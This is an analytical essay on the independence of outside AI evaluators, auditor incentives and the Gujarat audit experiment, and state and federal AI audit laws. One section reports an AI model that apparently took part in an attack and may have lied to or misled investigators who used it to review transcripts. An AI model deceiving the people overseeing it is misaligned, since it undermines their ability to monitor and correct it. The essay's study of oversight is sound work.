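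The damage to the evaluators is much the same either way. CNBC (2026) quotes Balesni saying that former colleagues were afraid to speak and worried that the company would search their personal phones for messages to outside groups. An employee whom OpenAI has approved to talk to Apollo now has to guess how much they can safely say. OpenAI could reduce that fear by telling staff in writing what they may share with assessors and promising not to punish anyone who follows those rules.

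Korbak had also feared that OpenAI would use the dismissals as a pretext to pull back from METR. OpenAI signed with METR a month later, though for a narrow assessment.

### How far the terms fall short of Altman's pledge

All three former employees see the November agreements as a retreat from what Altman promised. Balesni recalled seeing outside auditors negotiate for small improvements in access during his last week at OpenAI. He asked colleagues why these talks were happening at all, given Altman's public commitment, and nobody had a good answer.

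In Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026), Sydney Von Arx, founder of the AI safety research group Nightingale, said that only two of the four assessors seemed able to talk to employees, and that none could read OpenAI's Slack, its internal messaging service. Ordinary employees can do both. The lack of Slack access makes the attestation rule more restrictive, because written messages could provide the independent evidence that Apollo needs in order to publish what an employee has said.

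In many cases OpenAI also approves each member of the assessors' teams, according to Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026). Mother Jones' parent organisation is suing OpenAI over copyright. Screening people who will handle secrets is normal, but a company that can reject individuals could also keep out those most likely to challenge it.

In a post of 29 September, Apollo Research argued that meaningful external testing requires evaluators to have "employee-equivalent access", but seven weeks later it accepted much less. It has described the pilot as an ambitious first step towards broader rights. TecnoAndroid's *OpenAI accoglie sei valutatori di Apollo Research* reports that Apollo considered it essential to be allowed to explain the conditions and limits of its work in public. OpenAI's permission to do so has already been useful, since much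 of the criticism of the agreement draws on what Apollo disclosed.

In its defence, OpenAI says that embedded assessment has no agreed standards yet and that it expects to deepen its relationships with the assessors over time. It says it drew up its procedures with their input, to balance deep access with security, confidentiality and the integrity of the work. Lama Ahmad, who leads OpenAI's work on outside assurance, wrote that the assessors would get deep access to some of the most sensitive tools and models its researchers use. The company told NPR that assessors can ask to speak to employees who are not on the approved list.

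Standards are lacking, but Anthropic faced the same problem a month earlier and still gave METR access close to an employee's. Confidentiality is a better argument and might justify a narrow pilot, but it applied equally in September, when Altman made his pledge. As thezvi points out, OpenAI's announcement mentions the White House accord but not the pledge. The agreements plausibly satisfy the accord, which requires very little.

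### Investigating OpenAI with OpenAI's tools

METR took no fee for investigating the Hugging Face incident, but it depended on OpenAI for almost everything else. The report, *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026), came out on 26 August. Wijk and Cotra work for METR, and Greenblatt is a Redwood researcher who was on contract to METR.

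OpenAI set the dates the investigation would cover and at first planned for two days on its premises. It then invited the team back twice, for two days each time. The second visit was partly to answer questions about how OpenAI had put together the data. Before the third, the investigators noted in a draft that their data was incomplete, and OpenAI responded with a fuller set of transcripts. The extra visits needed OpenAI's consent, and they made the scrutiny considerably better. However, OpenAI was under intense public pressure at the time, which would not be the case in a routine assessment.

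The three investigators had about 1,300 very long transcripts and more than 70,000 messages and files to review. To finish the transcripts in their six days on site, each would have had to read more than 70 a day. They gave most of the reading to AI agents, using roughly $400,000 of free credits from OpenAI. TNW's *California is deciding who may verify AI* (2026) reports that the agents ran on GPT-5.6 Sol. A version of that model had taken part in the attack, and the investigators could not rule out that it had lied to them or deliberately misled them. Greenblatt called the result a "slop-vestigation" and later wrote that the agents' analyses were often wrong, overconfident or missing key details.

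METR could have found $400,000 elsewhere, since it had recently raised many times that in donations, but it would have struggled to replace the rest of what OpenAI provided. The investigators needed raw transcripts and unusually high rate limits on the model, and OpenAI would probably not have let them feed its agents' private reasoning into a competitor's system. A second model from a different developer, running on OpenAI's premises under the same confidentiality rules, would have given them a check on OpenAI's model. Developers this protective of their models may never agree to that, but an evaluator could at least ask to use an openly downloadable model, which it can run without any developer's help.

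OpenAI could redact any non-public information except the broad terms of the engagement. The investigators' private report included over 100 verbatim extracts from the agents' reasoning. OpenAI allowed 30 in the public version, so the investigators paraphrased some of the others. They stated that, except where noted, OpenAI had removed nothing else important to their conclusions.

Wijk and colleagues also admitted to a pressure that did not come from the contract terms. METR relies on good relations with AI companies, and they knew that a harsh report might discourage developers from inviting outsiders in after the next serious incident. They wrote in a footnote that this affected their judgment calls in drafting, editing and redaction, though they stood by their substantive conclusions. Few auditors would disclose this, and it is unusually direct evidence that the need for another invitation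 influences how a monitor writes.

### The reported offer for Goodfire

Another question about Goodfire's independence is whether OpenAI might one day own it. The Information reported that OpenAI considered buying Goodfire for more than $5 billion, and that Goodfire refused because it thought it could be more valuable if it didn't sell. thezvi treats the refusal as a sign of good motives, and turning down that much money does suggest that Goodfire cares about something other than money.

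Goodfire turned down one offer from OpenAI but could accept another. Its owners now know that OpenAI might pay billions for the company, and a public finding that embarrassed OpenAI could make a second offer less likely. During the engagement, OpenAI will also see how well Goodfire's software works on OpenAI's models, which a buyer would want to know. Goodfire may never consider any of this, but readers of its findings still have reason to want to know whether talks have resumed. Barring OpenAI from buying Goodfire during the assessment and for a year or two afterwards would remove most of the problem.

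## How the hiring and dismissal of company auditors affects what they report

Financial auditors have long been in the same position as OpenAI's evaluators, who would like the company to invite them back. Companies usually choose and pay their own auditors, so legislators have spent decades trying to stop auditors from softening their audits in the hope of another contract.

### What a renewal is worth

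Suppose an auditor earns a fee F each year. It values a dollar next year at d dollars today, and the client renews the contract each year with probability p. The value V of the engagement is this year's fee plus the discounted chance of being in the same position a year later:

V = F + dpV, which gives V = F / (1 − dp)

If the fee is $2 million and d and p are both 0.9, V is $2 million divided by 0.19, or about $10.5 million. All numbers in this example are illustrative.

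If the auditor finds something seriously wrong, and an adverse report would cut its chance of being renewed next time from 0.9 to 0.5, publishing that report costs it d(0.9 − 0.5)V, about $3.8 million, or nearly two years' fees. The client doesn't have to make a threat, because the auditor can work out this loss for itself.

Fear of getting caught discourages auditors from issuing false clean reports. But if such a report had a 10% chance of being discovered, the fines, lawsuits and lost clients would have to cost the auditor more than $38 million for honesty to be more profitable.

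The cost disappears when someone else assigns the auditor and ignores the client's wishes. The chance of renewal is then the same after either report, so the auditor loses d(0.9 − 0.9)V, which is zero. The engagement is still worth $10.5 million, but none of that depends on pleasing the client. This assumes a neutral assigner, because a regulator that disliked scandals could bring the cost back by dropping auditors who found them.

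Pooled funding alone helps much less. If a common fund pays the auditor but the company still chooses it, an adverse report still cuts the auditor's chance of renewal to 0.5 and costs it $3.8 million. An auditor that also sells the client $2 million of consulting a year, and would lose that work along with the audit, has twice as much at stake. This is one reason to worry about Anthropic's payment of Accenture.

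### The Gujarat experiment

The best evidence that changing these incentives changes what auditors report comes from factories in western India. In 1996 the High Court of Gujarat ordered plants with high pollution potential to submit a yearly environmental audit by a firm they hired and paid themselves. Auditors had to visit each plant three times a year and sample its air and water pollution. The state regulator recertified auditors every two years and could disqualify any that filed false reports.

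None of this made the audits reliable. Auditors and plants told Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues that a report could cost as little as $200 to $300 (*Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*, 2013). That was less than it cost to take and test the samples, so some auditors were presumably making up the numbers.

The researchers worked with the regulator on a two-year trial covering the audits for 2009 and 2010. Their sample was all 473 small and medium-sized plants that they found eligible for these audits in the regions of Ahmedabad and Surat, the state's two largest cities. They randomly put 233 plants in a treatment group and left 240 under the old system. For the treatment group they changed four things:

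1. The researchers randomly assigned each plant an auditor, which it had to use.
2. A central pool paid the auditor a flat fee of 45,000 rupees (about $900), enough to cover a proper audit and a small profit. Plants in the control group reported paying 24,000 on average.
3. Engineering colleges repeated a random 20% of the auditors' readings, usually within a couple of weeks and without warning the plant. Auditors knew about these back-checks but not when they would happen.
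4. In the second year, pay depended on how closely an auditor's readings matched the back-checks. The most accurate half got 52,500 rupees per audit, the next quarter 40,000 and the least accurate quarter 35,000.

Near the end of the second year, the researchers also ordered back-checks at some control plants, so they could compare reported with actual pollution in both groups. The readings for airborne particles show how the auditors had been cheating:

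| Readings between 75% and 100% of the legal limit | Control plants | Treatment plants |
|---|---|---|
| Auditors' reports | 73% | 39% |
| Back-checks | 19% | 14% |

Auditors reported most control plants as just inside the limit, where a reading would attract little attention. They reported 7% of plants as over the limit for particles, while back-checks found 59% over it. Across all pollutants, they falsely reported 29% of readings as compliant. The new system cut such false reports by about 80%.

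In the second year, 15 of the 34 audit firms worked for plants in both groups, and these same firms reported more pollution where the plant had not hired them. So even if better auditors volunteered for the treatment group, that does not explain the result.

Plants in the treatment group also polluted less. Their average pollution about six months after the last audits was 0.21 standard deviations lower than the control group's. Most of the reduction was in water pollution, and the change in air pollution was too small to distinguish from chance. A few very dirty control plants account for part of the gap, which shrinks to between 0.11 and 0.14 standard deviations if the most extreme readings are capped.

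The dirtiest plants made nearly all the cuts in pollution, and the share of readings within the legal limit hardly changed. This is probably because honest audits gave a plant a reason to clean up only if the regulator was likely to act on them. The regulator threatened closure or cut off utilities in fewer than 10% of cases where a plant was less than 1.5 times over the limit, but in more than 70% of cases where it was over ten times the limit.

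### What the experiment cannot separate

Because every plant in the treatment group received all the changes, the experiment can't show how much of the effect came from assigning the auditor, paying from a pool, raising the fee or checking the work. The sample was too small to test each change separately. The accuracy bonus is a partial exception because it began a year after the other changes. Reported pollution in the treatment group rose by about 0.26 standard deviations relative to the control group when the bonus started. That suggests the bonus helped, but the researchers had not randomised its timing, so something else that changed that year could explain the rise.

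Duflo and colleagues also argue that the parts of the reform depend on each other. Without back-checks, an auditor can pocket a higher fee or pass it back to the plant. Back-checks are less effective if plants can still choose their auditors, because a reputation for leniency still brings in work. Random assignment fails if the fee is too low to pay for the samples.

Anyone who cites Gujarat in support of pooled funding for AI evaluators should therefore also cite the other reforms in the package. The experiment also lasted only two years, and the researchers acknowledged that the engineering colleges might eventually collude with the auditors. They roughly estimated that the reform cost $1,300 per plant and brought benefits of $7,300, but this estimate rested mostly on assumptions they called strong.

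### Legal protection against dismissal

Financial regulators have mostly let companies keep paying their own auditors, but have made this arrangement harder for executives to abuse. The United States tightened its rules after the energy company Enron collapsed in 2001. In 2000, Enron had paid its auditor, Arthur Andersen, about $25 million for the audit and $27 million for other services.

Section 301 of the Sarbanes-Oxley Act of 2002 took control of the auditor away from the executives whose accounts it checks. At a listed company, a committee of the board now appoints, pays and oversees the auditor, and settles its disagreements with management. The committee's members can't take consulting or other fees from the company beyond their pay as directors. This arrangement helps most when executives want to hide something from the board, and less when the directors would also prefer not to hear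 bad news, since the committee is still part of the company being audited.

An American company that changes its auditor must also disclose the change publicly within four business days, under item 4.01 of Form 8-K, which it files with the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC). It must state whether the auditor resigned, declined to stand again or was dismissed, and describe any serious disagreements with the auditor during the last two financial years. The company must also ask the former auditor to state in a letter whether it agrees with this account, and file the letter publicly. If there was no disagreement to report, the company need not give a reason for the dismissal.

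This would be a cheap rule to copy for AI, since press accounts mention nothing like it in METR's arrangement with Anthropic.

European Union law goes further and restricts dismissal itself. Article 38 of the Audit Directive allows a company to dismiss its auditor only on proper grounds, which exclude differences of opinion over accounting treatment or audit procedures. The company and the auditor must both explain a dismissal or resignation to the authorities. But the article does not protect the auditor against non-renewal, so the cost in the worked example still applies.

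### Evidence for and against rotation

Mandatory rotation addresses renewal more directly by limiting how long the same partner or firm can audit a company. American law requires the lead partner to leave a company's audit after five years but lets the firm stay. The EU makes listed companies, banks and insurers change firms after ten years, though member states can allow 20 if the company holds a public tender, or 24 if it uses joint auditors.

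In the worked example, a ten-year limit makes little difference at first. An adverse report in the first year would still cost the auditor about $3.2 million in expected fees, compared with $3.8 million without the limit. The cost falls to $0.7 million by the ninth year and to zero in the tenth, when there is nothing left to renew. A single term that nobody could renew or cut short would remove the cost from the start.

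Evidence from Italy, which has required auditor rotation since the 1970s, offers some support for this. Italian auditors served three-year terms that the client could renew twice. Cameran, Prencipe and Trombetta found in a 2016 study that auditors became more conservative in their last three years, when they could no longer win another term.

One argument against rotation is that a new auditor doesn't know the company. Another study of Italy, by Cameran, Francis and colleagues in 2015, found that new auditors worked more hours in their first year and that the quality of reported earnings was lower in the first three years after a change. The US Government Accountability Office reviewed rotation in 2003 and thought it might not be the most efficient way to make auditors more independent.

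Gujarat's experience is evidence against relying on rotation alone. Its old system barred an audit firm from auditing the same plant for more than three years in a row, but the reports were still full of false readings. An auditor that had to leave one plant because of the limit could use its reputation for leniency to win another.

The United States decided against mandatory rotation of audit firms for political reasons. Congress left it out of the Sarbanes-Oxley Act, although three former SEC chairmen had testified in favour of it. The national audit overseer raised the idea again in 2011, and two years later the House of Representatives voted 321 to 62 to bar the overseer from requiring rotation. The bill never became law, but the overseer dropped the idea.

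### The overseer's own independence

That overseer is the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board (PCAOB), a nonprofit corporation that Sarbanes-Oxley created to set standards for audit firms, inspect them and punish misconduct. Audit firms do not choose it, and most of its money comes from a compulsory levy on listed companies and brokers, so a firm that resents an inspection can't retaliate by withholding a fee.

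The PCAOB is much less independent of the government. The SEC appoints its members and approves its budget and levy every year. Congress let the SEC remove members only for good cause, but in 2010 the Supreme Court struck down that protection by five votes to four in *Free Enterprise Fund v. PCAOB*. The Court assumed that the president could also remove SEC commissioners only for cause, and held that two layers of protection left the president with too little control. The ruling left the board in place but allowed the SEC to dismiss its members at will.

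In June 2026 the Supreme Court weakened the other layer of protection against removal. It upheld President Trump's dismissal of two members of the Federal Trade Commission and rejected the statutory limits on removing them, according to National Law Review's *Supreme Court Slaughters Humprey’s Executor* (2026). The reasoning covers agencies that exercise executive power, which seems to include the SEC. A president who wanted the PCAOB to go easier on auditors could probably replace the commissioners, who could then replace the board.

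Congress came close to abolishing the PCAOB in 2025. According to TXCPA's *Saved by the Byrd Rule* (2025), a House committee approved a plan in April to move the PCAOB's work into the SEC within a year, and the House passed it in May by 215 votes to 214, as part of a much larger budget bill. The plan would also have ended the levy, according to Ho's *Former regulators, academics say provision to eliminate PCAOB violates Byrd Rule* (2025).

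The PCAOB survived because budget bills that need only a simple majority in the Senate cannot carry provisions that mainly change policy. The Senate's parliamentarian ruled in June that the plan to eliminate the board was such a provision and would need 60 votes, according to the Journal of Accountancy's *Elimination of PCAOB can't remain in budget bill, Senate official rules*. The board has no expiry date, so it continued once the plan failed.

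The SEC could still change the board without Congress. In January 2026 it appointed a new chairman, Demetrios Logothetis, and three other new members, leaving only one previous member in place (SEC, 2026). Logothetis had spent 40 years at Ernst and Young, one of the largest firms the PCAOB inspects, before retiring in 2019. That gives him expertise but also long ties to the industry. His term runs until 2030, but the SEC can end it sooner.

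The SEC also approved a 2026 budget of $362.1 million, a cut of 9.4%, and reduced the levy by 18.4% to $306 million. SEC chairman Paul Atkins defended close control of the budget as a check on a powerful board and called the levy, in effect, a tax on companies and brokers. People who pay a compulsory levy should have some protection against waste, but the same control lets the SEC shrink inspections without openly ending any. The PCAOB's *Statement in Support of the Board's 2026 Budget* forecast 817 staff at the end of the year, 47 fewer than a year earlier.

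Other changes in 2026 point the same way. In June the PCAOB proposed dropping a rule that would have made the largest audit firms hire an outside expert to evaluate their quality controls (Corso, 2026, *PCAOB Eyes Rollbacks Of Biden-Era Quality Control Rules*). In August it planned to close its investor advocate's office (Cohn, 2026, *PCAOB reorganizes investor advocate and other offices*). The SEC is also building its own group to investigate auditors. *Reading Between the Lines* (National Law Review, 2026) interprets this as a sign that the PCAOB's enforcement work may move to the SEC.

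Abolition of the PCAOB may come up again. In June a House committee voted 28 to 23 to approve the SEC Reform and Restructuring Act, which would move audit oversight into the SEC, according to Modern Action, a site that explains legislation. The bill has been on the House calendar since September. For now the PCAOB is still operating. In November it approved a strategy running to 2030 and a $350 million budget for 2027, which still needs the SEC's approval, according to Umesh (2026), in *PCAOB approves five-year strategy and $350m budget for 2027*.

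### Rating agencies and the plan to assign them

Credit rating agencies had far fewer protections than auditors before the 2008 financial crisis. The agencies grade how likely a borrower is to repay, and banks paid them to grade securities built from mortgages. A bank could ask several agencies for a preliminary view and then hire the most generous one. An agency that gave a worse grade often earned little or nothing, and investors might never learn that the bank had consulted it.

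The US Financial Crisis Inquiry Commission found in 2011 that Moody's, one of the three big rating agencies, later downgraded 83% of the mortgage securities it had given its top rating in 2006. Conflicts of interest don't explain all of these downgrades, because the agencies' models also badly underestimated how far house prices could fall nationwide.

But some research does suggest that fees influence ratings. Duflo and colleagues cite a study of two teams inside one rating agency. The team that monitored existing ratings judged complex debt securities more accurately than the team closer to the business, and the gap between their judgments predicted later downgrades. Another study they cite compared an agency paid by borrowers with one paid by investors. The two agencies' ratings of the same companies differed most where the borrower-paid agency seemed to have the most business at stake.

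In 2008 New York's attorney general got the credit rating agencies to agree to take payment upfront, so they lost less money by giving a bank a low rating, but the bank could still hire a different agency next time.

In May 2010, the US Senate tried to stop banks from shopping for favorable credit ratings. An amendment by senators Al Franken and Roger Wicker would have created a board to choose which agency gave a complex security its first rating, though the bank would still have paid for it. The final Dodd-Frank Act instead required the SEC to study the plan, then write rules if it judged them necessary or appropriate. The SEC published the study in 2012 and held a public discussion in 2013, but never set up the assignment system.

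Opponents reasonably objected that investors might treat an assigned agency as officially approved, and that agencies guaranteed a share of the work might put less effort into competing on accuracy. The Senate plan let the board consider agencies' past performance, which was meant to address the second objection. Nobody found out whether that would have worked, which makes Gujarat's much smaller experiment more valuable.

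### What carries over to AI auditing

Brundage and colleagues draw on this history to propose independent audits of AI developers. They want auditors to disclose their financial ties, standard contract terms to stop companies from shopping for a friendly auditor, and people to observe a waiting period before moving between developers and auditors in either direction. They also recommend a nonprofit modelled on the PCAOB, which would write standards subject to government approval and could revoke an auditor's accreditation.

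They published this in January 2026, the month the SEC replaced most of the PCAOB's board. A similar body for AI would need better protection than the PCAOB has, such as a levy fixed by statute for several years and members appointed by more than one institution. American courts may not allow much protection against dismissal if the body exercises government power, so its funding and appointments would matter more.

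An appendix to the paper considers who could pay auditors in place of the companies they audit:

- **Insurers** need an accurate picture of the risks they cover, so the paper regards them as natural clients for an auditor. Their interest stops at the limit of the policy, however, and the worst AI accidents could cause losses far beyond what any insurer would agree to pay.
- **A regulator** could run a common fund. This comes closest to Gujarat, provided that the regulator also chooses the auditors.
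- **Businesses that use AI in high-stakes or regulated work** could pay. They want reliable products, but may care less about dangers inside the developer's own offices.
- **An industry-wide levy** could go to an industry body or an independent one. The paper argues that even a small levy could pay for many more audits. An industry body would leave the audited parties in charge of the money as a group, though no single company could punish its own auditor.

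The paper gives particular attention to insurers and regulators but recommends none of these models, because there is little evidence on how well they work. That caution seems right about who pays the auditor. The case for changing who chooses the auditor is stronger, because under every payment model listed, the auditor still has a reason to be lenient if the developer makes the choice. A proposal in California to assign auditors addresses that part of the problem.

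Assigning auditors at random is harder in AI because so few people are qualified. In January Brundage and colleagues estimated that specialist organisations, including government institutes, had only a few hundred full-time staff assessing the most advanced AI. The PCAOB alone employs more. AI evaluators also specialise, whereas the 42 audit firms in the first year of the Gujarat experiment were all certified to do the same work. Apollo concentrates on deception and SecureBio on biological risks, so random assignment could select an auditor with the wrong skills.

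This shortage is a much bigger problem for random assignment than for assignment in general. An outside body could deliberately choose the best-qualified evaluator, and that evaluator would still not risk losing its mandate over an adverse report as long as the developer had no say over renewal. The shortage would still weaken discipline, because a threat to disqualify a careless auditor is hard to believe when no other auditor can take its place. Brundage and colleagues suggest that evaluators with different skills could form consortia, which would help with coverage but leave even fewer independent teams to check the result.

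Gujarat's auditors also took measurements that a second team could repeat with the same equipment. AI evaluators still lack settled methods, so two could disagree in good faith about whether a model would deceive its developer. Back-checks would work better on narrower claims, such as whether a developer ran the tests it described or whether a monitoring system was switched on. Another evaluator could repeat a random fifth of those checks, as the engineering colleges did.

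AI audits take more preparation than a day of sampling at a textile plant. Duflo and colleagues thought auditors in complex settings might need assignments longer than a year, because learning a client's business takes time and money. A longer term would also suit embedded evaluators, and it would not make them more dependent on the developer if the developer could neither shorten nor renew it.

For evaluators like METR, the equivalent of F is access, so a body that assigns evaluators would need the legal power to order access as well as the money to pay the evaluators.

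## Audits required by law in Illinois, California and the FRONTIER Act

Evaluators such as METR have access to AI companies only when the companies allow it. A statute can make that access a right, and in July 2026 Illinois became the first American state to pass such a law. California and New York already imposed safety and reporting duties on large AI developers (Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, 2026, *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law*), but only Illinois requires them to hire an independent auditor every year.

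California followed in September with two laws that regulate AI auditors but don't require any developer to hire one. In Congress, the FRONTIER Act would require yearly audits of large developers. The largest of these would also need continuous assessment by an independent verification organization (IVO), a private body that a government licenses or designates to check AI companies. The bill was introduced in the House as H.R. 9925 on 23 July 2026, according to Digital Policy Alert's *Testing requirement in Frontier Risk Oversight, National Transparency, Independent Evaluation* (2026). It has not become law.

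| Text | Who chooses the auditor | Who pays | Who gets the unredacted findings | Who can revoke the auditor's status |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Illinois act (law) | Developer | Developer | Developer | Nobody, as there is no licence |
| California's SB 813 and AB 1405 (law) | Developer, if it wants an audit | Normally the developer | Developer | A state agency |
| FRONTIER Act, yearly audit (bill) | Developer | Developer | Developer and, under one clause, the Commerce Department | Nobody, as there is no licence |
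| FRONTIER Act, IVO (bill) | Developer, from licensed IVOs | Presumably the developer | Developer and the Commerce Department | The Commerce Department |

The developer chooses the auditor in every row of the table. The audit clauses also leave it free to change auditors halfway through the work or after a bad report, without explaining why.

### Illinois

From 1 January 2028, the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* requires certain developers to hire a third party each year to audit their compliance with the act's main section. The requirement applies to developers that have trained a model with more than 10²⁶ computing operations and that, with their affiliates, took in over $500 million in the previous year. Most of the main section concerns the developer's frontier AI framework, a public document explaining how it assesses and reduces the risk of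 a catastrophe. The framework must cover ten subjects, but the developer decides what to promise on each. The auditor mainly checks whether the developer kept those promises, so a developer that promised little can pass easily.

The act gives the auditor a right of access that METR and Apollo lack. The developer must give the auditor access to all materials reasonably necessary for the audit, including unredacted versions of documents it has published. It can require auditors to read them on its premises, take no notes and make no copies. These restrictions protect trade secrets, but an auditor without notes will find it hard to defend a disputed finding a year later. The clause does not mention interviews with staff.

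A developer cannot hire an auditor if either has a financial interest in the other. It can pay the auditor a fee, as long as neither the payment nor the amount depends on the result. The act doesn't define "financial interest". Owning shares in the developer would clearly disqualify an auditor, but it is less clear whether Accenture, which has a joint business group with Anthropic, could audit Anthropic. The attorney general or a court would have to decide.

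The fee rule also does not cover renewal. A developer can receive a harsh report, pay the full fee and hire a different auditor the next year, and still comply. The duty to have an audit continues by default, but each auditor's engagement can lapse every year.

If a developer dismisses an auditor before receiving its report, the auditor's findings may never be published, because the duty to publish begins only when the developer receives a report. For example, an auditor hired in February might warn in August that it has found a serious departure from the framework. The developer could dismiss it in September and hire another firm, which delivers a milder report in December. The second firm must describe its own methods and the information it reviewed, but it does not have to mention the first auditor. Illinois could fix this by adding a paragraph that copies the disclosure rule for listed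 companies that change auditor.

State officials may not see everything in the report either. Within 30 days of receiving it, the developer must publish a summary and a redacted copy, and send the redacted copy to the attorney general and the state's emergency management agency. The audit clause entitles officials only to the redacted version, even if they ask for more. At least one version of California's SB 1047, which the governor vetoed in 2024, would have given the state's attorney general the unredacted report on request, according to a summary by LegiPlex, a legislation tracker.

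The Illinois General Assembly exempted unredacted audit reports held by the state from freedom of information requests, so it seems to have expected officials to obtain some, perhaps in an investigation. Developers may redact only what is necessary to protect trade secrets, cybersecurity, public safety or national security, or to comply with the law. They must describe and justify the redactions where they can, but they make the first judgment about what is necessary, and officials who cannot read the original are poorly placed to challenge that judgment.

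Illinois requires auditors to have demonstrated competence, including experience of employing or contracting with people who know frontier AI safety, but no authority licenses them or certifies their competence in advance. A developer that hires an unqualified firm breaks the law, but it may choose the most lenient qualified firm. According to Latham & Watkins' *Illinois Joins Growing State-Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI* (2026), only the attorney general can enforce the act, with penalties of up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones. For a developer just above the revenue threshold, the first fine is at most 0.2% of a year's revenue, so bad publicity would probably worry it more.

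### California's two laws

SB 813 gives California's Government Operations Agency until 1 January 2028 to write the criteria for designating IVOs, the application requirements, and the procedures for suspending or terminating a designation. The deadline applies only to these rules, so the first IVO could be designated after that date.

An IVO may accept payment at market rates from the company it assesses, provided, as in Illinois, that the payment doesn't depend on the result. The agency must also consider whether an applicant is independent of that company in its operations and management. To develop the criteria, the agency must convene working groups that include engineers from competing AI companies as well as safety experts. Consulting the companies makes sense because they know the technology, but it also gives them a say in who is fit to assess them.

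No developer has to hire an IVO. Some may want to anyway, because an audit done to a standard under the law counts as relevant evidence in a lawsuit over harm from an AI system, though it does not settle the case. The successive versions of the bill reproduced in CalMatters' *SB 813* (2026) show that certification was at first a defence against liability for injury or property damage. A later version replaced this with a presumption that the developer had taken reasonable care, and legislators eventually removed that too. They were right to do so as long as developers choose their own verifiers, because protection from lawsuits would have given developers a strong reason to look for someone willing to certify their models.

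Legislators also removed the original bill's fixed term, which let the attorney general designate verifiers for three years at a time. A verifier's status would have lapsed unless the attorney general renewed it. Under the enacted law, a designation continues until the agency suspends or terminates it, unless the agency's own rules set an expiry date. This helps an IVO that has displeased state officials, because they would need grounds to end its designation and could not just let it expire.

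The companion law, AB 1405, sets up a register of auditors. CalMatters' *AB 1405* (2026) gives the enacted text. From 1 January 2029, only registered auditors may offer, sell or conduct audits of the internal controls, processes or systems that an AI product needs to comply with state law. Registration itself involves little more than a fee and some paperwork, but registered auditors must follow several rules on independence:

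- They cannot take an audit if a financial, business, employment or other relationship would reasonably be expected to impair their independence.
- They cannot audit a system that they materially designed, developed, implemented or operated for the client.
- They cannot assign anyone who, in the previous 12 months, held a job at the client with material responsibility for the subject of the audit.
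- Individual auditors cannot seek or negotiate a job with the client while they are working on the audit.

The first rule is broader than its counterpart in Illinois. Accenture's partnership with Anthropic is plainly a business relationship, so any dispute would be about whether it impairs Accenture's independence.

The last rule is weaker than the one legislators first proposed. The California Senate Judiciary Committee's *AB 1405* (2025) describes a version that barred auditors from taking a job with the client for 12 months after the audit. Under the enacted law, an auditor could apply for a job with the client as soon as the audit ends. Developers can pay far more than nonprofits, so the hope of a job could influence an auditor as much as the hope of another contract.

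The auditor delivers its report to the company, and AB 1405 does not require either to publish it or send it to the state. Under SB 813, IVOs report each year to the agency and the legislature on their methods, funding and governance changes, but they need not include what they found at any company. The agency can investigate complaints about a registered auditor and remove it from the register after giving it written notice and a chance to fix or contest the problem. The state's accountancy board instead investigates complaints about licensed accountants in good standing.

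The Business Software Alliance, a trade group, opposed the bill in 2025, arguing that AI auditing lacked comprehensive standards, rules of professional conduct and enough resources. These are good reasons to be careful about making audits compulsory, but weaker reasons to oppose a register, since AB 1405 supplies some of the rules of conduct that the group said were missing.

### California's November report

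In September 2026 Governor Gavin Newsom ordered state agencies to speed up their work on both laws and convened experts to recommend further changes. *Governor Newsom’s nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger* (Governor of California, 2026) announced the results on 18 November. The experts want the state to set baseline safety standards, to require independent testing and verification throughout the training, development and deployment of AI models, and to have the power to order an emergency shutdown.

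The report proposes state licences for auditors, which the state could revoke if an auditor lost its independence. The state would receive unredacted audit reports. The report also raises the possibility of the state assigning auditors to developers, which would address the main weakness in all the other texts.

None of this is law. Newsom has presented the recommendations as a blueprint for state legislation (Johnson, 2026, *Newsom touts an AI kill switch to halt dangerous OpenAI, Anthropic releases*), but his term ends in January 2027, so another governor will decide whether to sign any resulting bill. Assignment is also the proposal that developers have most reason to resist, and a bill can change greatly before it passes. In June 2026, SB 813 would have created a seven-member commission to write standards for AI auditors. By September, the bill had dropped the commission and instead directed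 the Government Operations Agency to identify existing standards.

### The FRONTIER Act

Jay Obernolte, a Republican, introduced the *FRONTIER Act* (2026) in the U.S. House of Representatives with Lori Trahan, a Democrat. The bill uses the same computing threshold as Illinois and sorts developers by their finances over the previous 36 months. A large developer had revenue above $50 million and spent at least $1 billion on AI development. A very large one had revenue above $5 billion and spent at least $10 billion. A new official, the Under Secretary of Commerce for AI Security, would run the scheme.

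The FRONTIER Act would require large developers to hire an auditor each year to check compliance with their own frameworks, under rules very similar to those in Illinois. The federal auditor would have better access, because the bill covers staff and systems as well as documents. The Under Secretary might also see more than Illinois officials do. A developer that redacts a publication would have to send her an unredacted copy, but another clause entitles her only to a redacted version of the audit report. The drafters need to settle which clause prevails.

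A very large developer would need an IVO as well as the yearly auditor. The IVO's task is harder because it has to judge whether the developer's safeguards are adequate, which the bill defines as good enough for a model's expected benefits to outweigh its catastrophic risk. Reporting would work like this:

1. The IVO decides how often to report, but at least every six months. It sends each report to the Under Secretary and the developer at the same time.
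2. Within 14 days, the developer tells the IVO how it will correct any problems.
3. Within another seven days, the IVO gives a signed opinion on whether those corrections are enough.
4. Within 30 days of receiving the report, the developer sends the Under Secretary its response, including the IVO's opinion, and publishes a redacted copy of the report.

If the IVO finds an imminent catastrophic risk, it must refer the matter to the Secretary of Commerce within 72 hours. The Secretary could then suspend or restrict the model.

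Simultaneous delivery is simple and probably the best rule in the bill, because the developer cannot suppress a finished report by hiring someone else. The developer could still dismiss an IVO before a report was due, and nothing in the bill clearly requires a dismissed IVO to report what it had found. The Under Secretary could order an extra assessment, which the bill allows after an incident or a significant change in risk, or to check earlier findings, but she would need to know that there was something to look for. Requiring every departing IVO to send her a final report would close this gap.

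Refusing access would cost a developer much more under the bill than in Illinois. The bill allows penalties of up to $1 million per violation and counts each day as a separate violation, so a developer that shut out its IVO for a year could owe $365 million.

The public would still read a redacted version. The Under Secretary, the attorney general and participating state attorneys general could challenge a redaction as too broad, and the Under Secretary would rule on it within 30 days. Neither the IVO nor an outside researcher could bring such a challenge. METR can at least dispute Anthropic's redactions in public, and Congress could give IVOs the same right.

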